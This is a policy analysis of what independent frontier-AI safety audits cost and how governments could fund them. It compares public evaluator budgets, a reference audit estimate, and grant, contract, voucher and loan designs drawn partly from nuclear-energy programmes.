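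On this basis, IFP estimates that a "limited" centre, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre, which could do everything the Trump administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan, would cost $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. The rest would pay for bringing experts into government, working with industry and other countries, support staff, and the additions for overhead, contracts and computing.

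*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security in November 2025, proposes a budget of $59.2 million and a staff of 100, including ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. The budget includes $5 million for computing and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel.

| Estimate | Annual cost | Staff | Main tasks |
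|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited centre | $26 million | About 57, at IFP's rates | Basic evaluations and standards |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 | Evaluations, security and work with industry |
| IFP, equipped centre | $84 million | About 185, at IFP's rates | All the AI Action Plan's tasks for the centre |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff | Evaluations, research, emergency warnings and secure computing |

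IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000, and Egan and colleagues estimate about $342,000. Both used federal pay scales, so their agreement is weak evidence of what specialists cost on the open market. Egan and colleagues would spend a third of their budget on contracts, grants, events and travel, while IFP would spend about $7 million of its $84 million on contracts and grants. The Federation of American Scientists gives its centre the most ambitious job, including direct warnings to the president, and its cost range is correspondingly wide. All three want a larger CAISSI, and their totals depend heavily on how much work they assign to it.

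### Building the reference audit

These are annual budgets for whole organisations, so they do not give the price of one audit. IFP's method can produce an illustrative figure for a hypothetical audit in which ten people spend eight weeks examining a model and its developer's safety claims.

| Item | Calculation | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 people × 8 weeks × $350,000 ÷ 52 | $538,000 | $538,000 |
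| Overhead | 10% of staff cost | $54,000 | $592,000 |
| Contracting | 10% of $592,000 | $59,000 | $652,000 |
| Computing | 8% of $592,000 | $47,000 | $699,000 |

This total, rounded to $700,000, is the cost of the reference audit. The figure is illustrative because the team size and the length of the work are assumptions, and no auditor has quoted it as a price. It excludes the developer's costs, such as staff time spent answering questions and any delay to the release.

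Real projects vary widely in size. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, work that would cost about $20,000 at IFP's rate. The reference audit represents a substantial examination of one model, but it is far smaller than Accenture's embedded evaluation at Anthropic.

Staff pay has the greatest effect on the total, because IFP sets every other item as a percentage of it. IFP uses the same salary for everyone and acknowledges that this is too low for senior technical staff. If each team member cost $700,000 a year, the audit would cost $1.4 million. A private auditor must also pay its staff between contracts. If staff spend two-thirds of the year on paid audits, the fee for the reference audit has to rise by half, to about $1.05 million, before any profit. The 10% for overhead may be slightly too high, since the $350,000 already covers offices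 and administration. Without it, the reference audit would cost about $635,000.

Dividing each centre's whole budget by its staff gives a rough check on the $700,000 estimate. Egan and colleagues' centre would spend $592,000 a year per employee, or about $910,000 for ten people over eight weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' figures give $1.3 million to $1.6 million for the same team and period, pairing its lowest budget with its smallest technical staff and its highest with its largest. Both calculations include grants, research and other work that a single audit would not need, but they suggest that $700,000 is towards the low end.

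Computing costs could change the total much more. IFP's 8% for computing suits an organisation where many employees write standards or meet officials, but an intensive test might need a far larger share. Suppose an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour and the auditor runs chips day and night for the full eight weeks. The table uses the Federation of American Scientists' range of 128 to 512 chips and keeps the other costs the same.

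| Computing used | Computing cost | Total cost of audit | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's 8% | $47,000 | $0.70 million | 7% |
| 128 chips | $516,000 | $1.17 million | 44% |
| 512 chips | $2.06 million | $2.72 million | 76% |

The $3 price is an assumption, and chips in a highly secure facility would cost more. If a sponsor budgets $700,000 for every audit, the money may run out partway through the most demanding tests. The sponsor could pay for computing separately or require the developer to supply it.

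### The cost of methods and the cost of one more audit

The reference audit assumes that suitable tests already exist. Developing a test involves designing the tasks, trying them on several models, finding the faulty questions and checking that a high score indicates a dangerous ability. This work costs the same whether auditors use the test once or a hundred times. Each further audit adds mainly staff time and computing.

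If a test costs F to develop and is used in n audits, each of which adds a cost of c, the average cost per audit is F/n + c. With a $4 million test and the $700,000 reference audit, that average is $4.7 million for one audit, $1.1 million for ten, and $800,000 for 40.

The longer a test stays useful, the more audits can share it. IFP expects that many tests will run for years before they need major updates, which would let a new centre hire engineers to build them and later move those engineers to other work. That looks optimistic for tests of ability. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's best score on one set of graduate-level science questions rose from 36% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, which was better than human experts, and then to 85% in 2025. Once every new model does well on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them. If an auditor carries out five audits a year and its $4 million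 test lasts two years, the average audit costs $1.1 million, compared with $1.5 million if the test lasts only one year.

Secure facilities also become much cheaper per audit when auditors share them. If the Federation of American Scientists' set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million pays for ten years of use, it adds between $310,000 and $550,000 to each audit at 50 audits a year. At five a year, it adds between $3.1 million and $5.5 million, several times the price of the reference audit. Building a separate facility for each of ten auditors would waste a great deal of money, but sharing one would leave them all dependent on whoever ran it.

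An auditor that charges only the added cost of each audit, $700,000, never recovers the fixed cost of the test. If it charges the average cost, which includes a share of the test, it may lose small developers who could have paid the added cost alone. A sponsor can avoid both problems by paying for the test once, publishing as much of it as is safe, and letting auditors charge only for their own work.

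Repeat audits are cheaper when little has changed. If five people returned for two weeks after each update to rerun the old tests and check that the developer had fixed the faults they found earlier, each visit would cost about $87,000 at IFP's rates. A developer with one new model and three updates in a year would pay about $960,000, compared with $2.8 million for four full audits. The saving depends on the updates being small, and a developer would have good reason to describe a major change as an update, so the auditor should decide which examination the new version needs.

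### Current public budgets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). FedScoop reported the same amount for fiscal 2026 and each of the two years before it. The 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave the centre "up to $10,000,000" within a larger allocation for AI work at NIST.

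Many accounts give $15 million instead, including *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. IFP reached that figure by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The figure is reasonably accurate for the money available in 2026, but the regular budget is $10 million.

At IFP's rates, $10 million pays for about 22 people, including their overhead, contracts and computing. The same amount could instead buy 14 reference audits, with nothing left for new tests, standards or research. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least 20 times that amount each year in embedded evaluation.

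Congress has not settled the centre's budget for 2027. The president asked for $27 million, about what IFP thinks a limited centre needs. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, but a separate appropriations law would have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he proposed that amount in committee and then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require.

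Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, the same outlet reported in *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). When Congress extended the previous year's spending in 2025, the centre's funding stayed at $10 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the committee's 2027 draft lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate amount for CAISSI.

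Britain spends much more. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which did not report how many years the money would cover. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget would rise to £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the £120 million at $161 million. At that exchange rate, £60 million a year is about $80 million, which fits the Associated Press comparison with CAISI.

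IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISSI needs, because the cost of testing depends on how many models there are and how thoroughly testers examine them, and hardly at all on the size of the government paying for it. Testing a model takes the same work in either country, and the two governments examine many of the same models.

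Much of this money may not reach independent auditors. Public evaluators spend much of their budgets on their own staff, and testing is only part of their work. The AI Security Institute also conducts research, advises policymakers and has committed more than £15 million to grants. Even IFP's equipped centre would have only about $7 million a year for contracts and grants, enough for ten reference audits if it spent all of it on them.

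## Grants, contracts and subsidised testing

A government that does not need its money back can give an auditor a grant or a contract, give a small developer a voucher for an audit, or provide free computers and secure rooms. British and European public bodies already use grants and contracts for AI safety work, mostly to pay for research and new tests. Nuclear energy provides the working example of a voucher and the closest precedent for sharing the cost of an outside review.

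The table shows the usual terms, which a sponsor can change.

| Design | Who applies | Who selects | What triggers payment | Who owns the results | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to build capacity | Auditor or research group | Public agency, often with expert reviewers | The award, then progress reports or invoices | Auditor, often with a duty to publish | The money stops before clients arrive |
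| Contract for a named audit | Auditors, by bidding | The agency that wants the audit | Delivery of the agreed work | The agency | The developer refuses access, or the tender takes too long |
| Voucher | Small developer | The agency approves the developer, who picks an approved auditor | The auditor's invoice | Developer, unless the terms require disclosure | The developer picks a lenient auditor |
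| Free computing or facilities | Auditor or developer | Whoever runs the facility | No cash; the operator allots time | The user | Queues, delays and building costs |

### Grants to auditors

A new auditor with a team of ten needs about $2.6 million to operate for nine months before its first fee arrives, at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per employee. A grant can cover that, and the auditor does not have to repay it if clients are slow to appear. A careful sponsor would pay in instalments as the auditor reaches milestones that an outsider can check, such as passing a security inspection or completing a trial audit of an open model.

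Grants also suit shared tests, which no single developer will pay for, because the sponsor can pay once and make publication a condition of the grant. But even a well-spent grant does not give an auditor access to a developer's models, and if several new auditors receive money at once, they may only bid up the pay of the same few specialists.

Britain has set up an AI Assurance Innovation Fund ("assurance" is the government's term for checking AI systems). The fund is part of the plans in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* to improve the quality of outside firms that do this work. The OECD's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), puts the fund's size at £11 million, for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, especially for highly capable AI. The fund concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, so much of the money may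 go to checking AI where businesses use it. Applications were due to open in spring 2026, according to MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). The OECD listed the fund as active in July 2026 but named no recipients.

In January 2026 the government gave £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's public measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) called the centre a central pillar of the fund. If the £10.5 million came out of the fund's £11 million, only £500,000 would be left for others. Auditors could still benefit from the centre's tools, but the centre would do little to help a start-up pay its staff.

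The AI Security Institute also gives grants through its Challenge Fund, which offered £5 million in 2025, with up to £200,000 for each project. Researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, and DSIT promised to prioritise ideas that would not go ahead without the money. At the exchange rate MLex used, £200,000 is about $270,000, less than 40% of the price of the reference audit. A grant of that size is better suited to developing a new test than to building an audit firm.

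The institute's larger scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research into making AI systems behave as intended. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with grants averaging about £450,000 and capped at £1 million. About a fifth of that money came from the developer OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Pooling OpenAI's money with that of governments and charities weakens the link between the company and any one researcher, but OpenAI contributed voluntarily and can decline to do so again.

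Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, has offered organisations registered in Britain up to £4.5 million for shared benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The stated purpose of the competition, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, is to help the AI industry grow. It would be useful to auditors only if some winners chose to measure dangerous abilities or weak safeguards.

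### Government contracts

A contract suits a government that already knows what it wants examined. The European Commission's AI Office, which has to judge the risks of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, put out a tender for help from outside specialists. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender's value at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five of them each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and AI systems interact. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

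A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group must supply threat models (accounts of how someone might misuse AI to cause harm), benchmarks, and assessments of frontier models. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, valued the lot at €1.8 million. At 2025 exchange rates that would buy about three reference audits, but it must also pay for workshops and new tests.

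Under this arrangement, the developer does not choose or pay the evaluator, which removes the main conflict of interest in private audits. The Commission also has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and appoint outside experts to help. Its contractors therefore do not depend entirely on a developer's goodwill, whereas American contractors have no comparable legal backing.

According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission will keep the new tests secret. This stops developers from training a model to pass them, but another auditor studying the same question about the same model may have to pay to develop a similar test. A sponsor could publish the method and a set of practice questions while keeping the actual test questions secret.

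Tenders are slow. In one, bids closed on 25 August 2025, and SecureBio (2026), a member of the winning group, announced the result on 3 February 2026, more than five months later. A developer planning a release next month will not wait that long. A government that wants audits before release therefore needs a framework contract, which settles prices, confidentiality and conflicts of interest in advance and lets officials order each audit when a model is ready.

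SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISSI to develop tests of biological threats. Working for two governments gives a small evaluator some protection if either cuts its budget. It also suggests that few organisations can do this work, and a government with two or three possible bidders has little bargaining power over price.

### Vouchers for small developers

The US Department of Energy gives vouchers to nuclear companies through its Gateway for Accelerated Innovation in Nuclear (GAIN). The money goes to a national laboratory that does the work, not to the company, which covers at least 20% of the cost in money or in kind (GAIN, 2025). One early round included $500,000 for Terrestrial Energy and $130,000 for Vega Wave Systems, according to GlobalSpec. The programme is still running, and four companies won vouchers in a recent round (Nuclear News, *GAIN makes diverse selections for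 its third round of awards this year*, 2026).

If the scheme were applied to AI, a small developer could apply to an agency for a voucher worth perhaps $560,000, add $140,000 of its own and use the total to pay an approved auditor. The developer could spend the voucher only on the audit, and the agency would see the auditor's invoice.

If developers can take their vouchers to any approved auditor, lenient auditors will attract more of them, just as they attract more business when developers pay with their own money. GAIN's record is no guide to this risk. Under GAIN, a national laboratory helps a reactor company solve a technical problem and both want the project to succeed, whereas an AI auditor has to be willing to tell its client that the model is unsafe. The funding agency could avoid the risk by assigning the auditor itself, and it could require the auditor to send it every report so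 that a developer cannot hide a bad one.

Vouchers also increase demand without increasing supply. If only three auditors qualify and each can do five reference audits a year, the holder of the sixteenth voucher has to wait.

### Free computing and secure facilities

In-kind support is useful when the main obstacle to an audit is one expensive input. If a public computing centre supplied the 128 chips for the $1.17 million version of the reference audit, the auditor would need only about $650,000 in cash. The Alignment Project already offers computing resources alongside its grants, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft and OpenAI fund UK AI alignment project*.

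The European Union also co-funds testing and experimentation facilities, where companies can try out AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. These sites were designed to provide realistic settings, such as a hospital ward for testing a robot. They were not designed for auditing frontier models, which requires a building secure against foreign spies when the auditor holds a copy of the model's weights.

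The estimated cost of such a building can more than double, as it did for an American nuclear research project. The Department of Energy planned a laboratory where private companies could test reactors using the most closely guarded class of nuclear material. In June 2023 it expected to convert an existing building for $65.6 million to $98.2 million. After builders' bids and an independent review, the estimate rose to $207.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department switched to a new building, which it expects to finish in 2029 for $85 million to $125 million, including money already spent on the old plan.

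A secure facility for AI audits could run into similar problems. Until it opened, auditors would still have to work on developers' premises for tests that require a model's weights.

### Grants towards nuclear licensing fees

The nearest existing equivalent to a subsidy for AI audits is a public programme in the United States that offers to cover part of what nuclear developers pay for an outside safety review. Companies that want to build a new kind of reactor need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which charges them for its staff's time. *Options for Implementing the Advanced Nuclear Energy Licensing Cost-Share Grant Program* (White, 2024) reports that the rate was $300 an hour in 2024 and that a review can cost millions of dollars.

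Congress created the programme in 2018. Under *42 U.S.C. § 16280*, the energy secretary must fund "a portion" of the commission's fees and seek a variety of technologies. A general law on energy research, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, governs the exact share. It normally requires private money to cover at least 20% of research and development and at least 50% of demonstration or commercial projects. It also forbids the department to make repayment a condition of the award, so the department cannot turn these grants into loans.

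The department applies the two rates to different stages of licensing, as set out in the *U.S. Advanced Nuclear Energy Licensing Cost-Share Grant Program* notice.

| Term | Before a licence application | After the NRC accepts an application |
|---|---|---|
| Largest public share | 80% | 50% |
| Expected size of award | $5,000 to $200,000 | $100,000 to $8 million |
| Expected number of awards | 1 to 20 | 0 to 5 |
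| Longest project | Two years | Four years |

At the 2024 rate, a $200,000 grant plus the company's $50,000 would pay for about 830 hours of the regulator's time. An early review can reveal a serious design problem before the company spends millions on a full application, which is a good reason for the higher public share at that stage.

Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments and tribes can apply to a U.S. Department of Energy programme that pays only for Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees. Federal reviewers give 35% of the marks for how far a project would close regulatory gaps or speed up deployment, 30% for technical feasibility, 25% for previous dealings with the regulator and 10% for the team's experience. According to the department's *Questions and Answers* on the programme, a recipient sends it the regulator's invoice and gets back the public share. The recipient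 cannot count its own staff time towards its share or cover that share with a loan from the department.

The department announced the first $13 million in January 2025, more than six years after Congress passed the law, and described the grants as help for "first movers" (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). Companies that applied that spring were later told to expect a decision in July 2026. In October 2026 the department moved the deadline for the next round from 30 September to 30 November and changed the expected decision dates again. The official listing, *Advanced Nuclear Energy Licensing Cost-Share Grant Program* (2025), still shows 25 planned awards totalling $50 million, but the department does not appear to have announced any. The department had earlier paid the same 80% share of a similar review, giving General Atomics $380,655 towards a $475,819 examination of a new reactor fuel.

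The programme offers AI policy a useful design but very little evidence of results. Its best feature is that the Department of Energy provides the subsidy while the NRC does the review. A reactor company cannot look for a more lenient regulator, so the subsidy does not weaken the review. But an AI developer that chose its own auditor and then claimed back 80% of the fee would keep all its usual power over the auditor while paying only a fifth of the fee.

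The department says it expects companies that receive the larger grants to win approval from the NRC by the end of the project, a term that would be dangerous to copy. It reimburses them for what the regulator invoices, whatever the regulator decides, but they also need the department's agreement to continue each year. A sponsor of AI audits should make clear that a report that leads a developer to cancel a model's release is as good a use of the grant as a clean one.

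### A matching grant for the reference audit

A 50% matching grant for the $700,000 reference audit would leave the developer to pay $350,000, and an 80% grant would leave it to pay $140,000. If the developer would have bought the audit anyway, the sponsor has spent $350,000 or $560,000 without making the public safer.

Suppose 100 small developers are considering an audit. Each expects a private benefit from it, such as a new customer. After subtracting the cost of any delay, these benefits are spread evenly between $0 and $1 million. A developer buys the audit if its net benefit at least equals its share of the fee.

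| Public share | Audits bought | Extra audits | Public cost | Spent on audits that would have happened anyway | Public cost per extra audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | $0 | $0 | n/a |
| 50% | 65 | 35 | $22.8 million | $10.5 million | $650,000 |
| 80% | 86 | 56 | $48.2 million | $16.8 million | $860,000 |

Raising the grant from 50% to 80% of an audit's price adds 21 audits and costs the public another $25.4 million, or $1.21 million per extra audit. This is more than the full price of an audit because the sponsor also has to give more to the 65 developers who had accepted the smaller grant.

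If a grant covers a share s of an audit's price C, and a fraction w of recipients would have bought the audit without it, the public spends sC/(1 − w) per additional audit. This is more than the audit's full price when w is greater than 1 − s. That happens with a 50% grant if more than half the recipients would have bought the audit anyway, and with an 80% grant if more than a fifth would have.

The waste may still be worth accepting. Spending $1.21 million is well justified if an audit prevents $50 million of expected harm, but if it prevents only $1 million, the sponsor should stop at 50%.

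Governments try to avoid funding projects that would go ahead anyway by asking whether applicants need the money. DSIT's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which supports British AI companies but does not pay for audits, normally covers 50% of a project and goes up to 70% only when the project would not otherwise go ahead. Since every applicant has a reason to say that it would not, it is safer to rely on facts that officials can check, such as a developer's revenue or whether the law already requires it to buy an audit. Illinois will require some companies to hire an auditor from 2028, and a grant for those audits would be almost entirely wasted.

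A high public share also gives developers less reason to care about price. If an auditor raised its price from $700,000 to $1 million for the same work, a developer with an 80% grant would pay only $60,000 of the increase. The NRC's standard hourly rate prevents this kind of overcharging in nuclear licensing. An AI scheme would need to cap daily rates or the total cost it would share.

### American plans since 2024

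In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, called for more federal support for independent AI auditing and red-teaming, through research money, prizes, education, datasets and computing. It also wanted the government to learn to carry out evaluations itself. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reported worries that evaluators lacked staff, data, computing power and money, and that the companies hiring them could compromise their independence.

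The government has since focused mostly on its own testing, although CAISI also hires some outside contractors, such as SecureBio. An executive order in June 2026 set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers that take part may give the government a model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

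*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money because they work under long-term government contracts that restrict what they can do for anyone else. They also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which would save much of the cost of setting up new assessors. However, they would still depend on the Defense Department, a large customer for AI, and would be in an awkward position if they found fault with a model the department wanted to use.

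A bill called the EPIC Act would add private money by creating a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept gifts from companies, philanthropists and others for NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP expects such a foundation to pay for fellowships and industry partnerships, which are hard to run under federal rules, while Congress continues to fund CAISI's core work. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one, and they will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

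The foundation could raise money quickly, judging by how much METR has collected from donors. But the companies most likely to give are the ones whose models CAISSI tests. A developer might fund a fellow who then tests its next model. The foundation could reduce the risk by publishing every gift, refusing to let donors choose projects or people, and not using developers' money to test their own products. Gifts would still be voluntary, unlike compulsory fees, so donors could stop giving after a critical report.

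### Continuing work on yearly budgets

Grants are least reliable for ongoing work. Auditors have to keep a team together between releases, but a sponsor whose funding depends on yearly votes cannot promise to pay that team next year. A team of ten costs $3.5 million a year at IFP's rates. If its grant arrives three months late, the team needs $875,000 in reserve or it starts losing people to AI companies.

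Late grant decisions have already caused trouble for nuclear research at American universities. The Department of Energy invited applications for its 2026 grants before it had announced the winners for 2025. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE releases 2025 NEUP and NSUF funding* (2026), Todd Allen of the University of Michigan said the late notice had made departments across the country cautious about recruiting students. One department at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, admitted nearly 40% fewer graduate students than the year before, although more had applied.

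The licensing grants have the same weakness. The department describes $50 million in funding over five years but promises none of it in advance, and a company with a four-year award must still apply each year to continue. For 2027 the department has asked Congress to cut the budget line that includes these grants from $25 million to $18 million, though it plans to keep offering the grants.

Congress can reduce the problem by letting an agency carry unspent money over from one year to the next, as it does for much energy research. The agency can then set aside the full cost of a multi-year grant at the start. For a team of ten over three years, that would come to $10.5 million, more than CAISI's regular budget for 2026.

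## Public loans, guarantees and repayable grants

A government that lends expects most of its money back, so a loan programme can pay for more audits than a grant programme with the same budget. At $700,000 per reference audit, $10 million in grants would pay for 14 audits. If the government expected to lose 22% of the value of each loan, the same $10 million could support 64.

No government appears to lend specifically for AI audits. The nearest public credit is for American AI exports, for which the US Export-Import Bank approved insurance, guarantees and loans in May 2026 (Caldwell, 2026, *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push*). NIST, the parent agency of the US testing centre, has a loan programme, but for chip factories.

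A lender for audits would have to base its design on programmes in other fields. Two American examples have long public records. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees bank loans to small companies through its main programme, 7(a), and the Energy Department's loan office finances energy projects that private lenders avoid.

### One loan from application to repayment

Suppose a small developer has a customer who will sign a contract only after an independent audit. The contract would add $300,000 a year to the developer's profit, but the developer can't spare the $700,000 the audit would cost. It applies to a public lender for a five-year loan at 3% interest.

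The lender first asks for proof that private lenders have refused, a requirement the SBA calls the "credit elsewhere" test. Under SBA's *Credit not available elsewhere* (1996), a bank must certify that the applicant cannot get the loan on reasonable terms without government help. The bank considers the applicant's industry, its collateral, the time it needs to repay and whether it has been operating for two years or less. A young AI company with no collateral would pass easily. But the test is mainly about credit, and most AI start-ups raise money by selling shares. Banks might still refuse a company that has raised $50 million from investors, so a lender for audits should also consider the applicant's cash.

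The SBA's experience also shows how easily the test becomes a formality. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited 18 lenders and read 238 loan files for its 2009 report *Small Business Administration*. Lenders tended to cite one of six permitted reasons without explaining how it applied to the borrower. The SBA then told them to record specific reasons, but more than 40% of its lender reviews in 2016 still found violations of the test, according to deBanked's *Agency Finds Some SBA Loan Lenders in Violation of Regulation*. A poorly documented file doesn't prove that the borrower could have found a private loan, so these figures don't show how much of the lending was unnecessary.

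Moving the checks to the government did not solve the problem. Between August 2023 and December 2024 the SBA used its own system to screen 73,302 loans worth about $32 billion. *SBA's Screening of 7(a) Loan Applications Under its Risk Mitigation Framework* (2026), by the agency's inspector general, found the system inadequate for deciding who was eligible. If the SBA approved an applicant and later found it ineligible, the agency could not refuse the bank's claim on that ground. The SBA made lenders responsible for the checks again in June 2025. A programme making a few dozen audit loans a year could read every applicant's accounts.

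Next, the lender approves the version of the model to be audited, the tests, the auditor's access and the maximum price. The Energy Department's loan office usually commissions an independent engineer to examine a project's technology, finances and risks, according to GAO's *DOE Loan Programs*. A lender for audits could similarly ask outside testers to review the plan. It should also check the plan again just before paying, because an AI model can change significantly while the developer waits for a loan. GAO found that the energy office judged early in the process whether a project was innovative, and in one case did not reassess this after the project's software had changed significantly.

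The lender pays the auditor directly, so the developer cannot spend the money on something else. The lender might pay 40% at the start and the rest on delivery of a complete report, whatever the report concludes. If the developer blocks the auditor's access, the lender stops paying, and the developer still owes whatever the auditor has already earned. The auditor sends the report to the developer and to a public evaluator at the same time.

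Repayment begins a year later. Five yearly payments of about $152,800 total $764,000, and each year's profit from the new contract is almost twice the payment due. If the developer stops paying, the lender can pursue the developer's other assets, but it cannot repossess and resell an audit.

This process would have to move much faster than energy lending. GAO found that, among applications submitted since 2016, the median first screening took 8.7 months, the detailed review 11.7 months and the final stage 5.4 months. The quickest application took just over 13 months in all. A lender for audits could approve a developer's credit in advance, so that only the audit's scope had to be settled once the model was ready.

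### Credit subsidy cost

US law requires agencies to count the expected loss on a loan when they make it. The *Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990* defines the cost of a direct loan as the money the government pays out minus the present value (worth in today's money) of what it expects to get back, after allowing for defaults, fees and recoveries. The definition excludes administrative costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimating the Value of Subsidies for Federal Loans and Loan Guarantees* explains that agencies calculate present values using the interest rate on government debt.

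For a loan L with n equal yearly payments of P, a government interest rate of r and a fraction c of payments collected, the formula is:

Cost = L − c × P × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ r

For the reference audit, the loan L is $700,000, the annual payment P is about $152,800 and the number of payments n is 5. If the government's own rate r is 4%, all five payments together are worth about $680,500 today. If the government collects 80% of each payment on average, it can expect about $544,400. The public cost is therefore about $155,600, or 22% of the loan. Only about $19,500 of that comes from charging 3% interest when the government's own rate is 4%, and the rest comes from missed payments.

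The result depends heavily on the share collected, which nobody knows for AI audits.

| Share of payments collected | Public cost per loan | Cost as share of loan | Loans supported by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $53,600 | 8% | 186 |
| 80% | $155,600 | 22% | 64 |
| 60% | $291,700 | 42% | 34 |
| 50% | $359,800 | 51% | 27 |

If the lender collects less than about 51%, a grant for half the audit would cost the public less than the loan and would leave the developer with no debt to the government.

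The White House (2026) publishes yearly estimates for existing federal programmes, and these estimates offer a rough comparison. The ones below are for loans made in fiscal 2027.

| Programme | Expected default rate | Expected recovery after default | Cost as share of loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA 7(a) guarantees | 6.9% | 31% | 0% |
| Energy Department, innovative projects | 22.3% | 55% | 3.3% |
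| SBA microloans | 7.5% | 69% | 9.2% |
| Defence Department, Office of Strategic Capital | 34.0% | 45% | 10.0% |
| SBA disaster loans | 28.2% | 32% | 18.4% |
| Reference audit loan (illustrative) | 20% | 0% | 22.2% |

The Energy Department expects more defaults than the audit example assumes, yet its loans cost the public much less, partly because a failed power project leaves equipment and land to sell. If an audit lender could recover 55% of what borrowers failed to pay, its cost would fall from 22% to about 12%. The Energy Department can also charge up to two percentage points more than the government's own interest rate. At 6% interest, the audit loan would cost the public 15%, if the higher rate did not cause more defaults or drive away the safest borrowers.

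The legal measure probably understates the true cost, partly because it omits the staff who screen applicants and collect payments. Two months of an employee's time on one loan, at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, would add about $58,000, or another 8% of the loan. The same two months would be a negligible share of a loan for a $1 billion power plant.

Second, discounting at the government's interest rate ignores market risk, the danger that many borrowers will fail together when the economy is weak. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* finds that new federal loans and guarantees will save $15.3 billion under the legal method but cost $51.9 billion once the calculation includes market risk. AI developers could easily fail together if investors lost interest in the industry. As a rough allowance for this risk, discounting the audit loan's payments at 8% instead of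 4% raises the public cost to about $212,000, or 30%.

Estimates can also be badly wrong even for programmes with decades of history. The government expected a 12.3% profit on the farm ownership loans it issued in 2022, but the White House now estimates a small loss, mainly because interest rates changed. A new audit programme would have no repayment history, so it should start small and revise its estimates before lending more.

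### Guaranteeing a bank's loan

With a guarantee, a bank lends its own money and the government promises to cover part of any loss. The US Small Business Administration guarantees between 50% and 85% of loans of up to $5 million, according to American Banker's *SBA moves to increase lender fees in flagship program*. The bank handles the payments, and it has a reason to check the borrower because it bears the rest of any loss.

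A 75% government guarantee on a $700,000 bank loan for the reference audit would cover $525,000. If a fifth of borrowers defaulted before paying anything and the bank recovered nothing, the government could expect to pay out $105,000 per loan. For a loan of this size in fiscal 2026, the SBA charged 3% of the guaranteed amount upfront and 0.55% a year on the guaranteed balance, according to *FY 2026 Loan Fees and Clarification of Fee Calculation* by NAGGL, a trade group for SBA lenders. Those fees would bring in about $22,000, leaving a public cost of roughly $83,000, or 12% of the loan.

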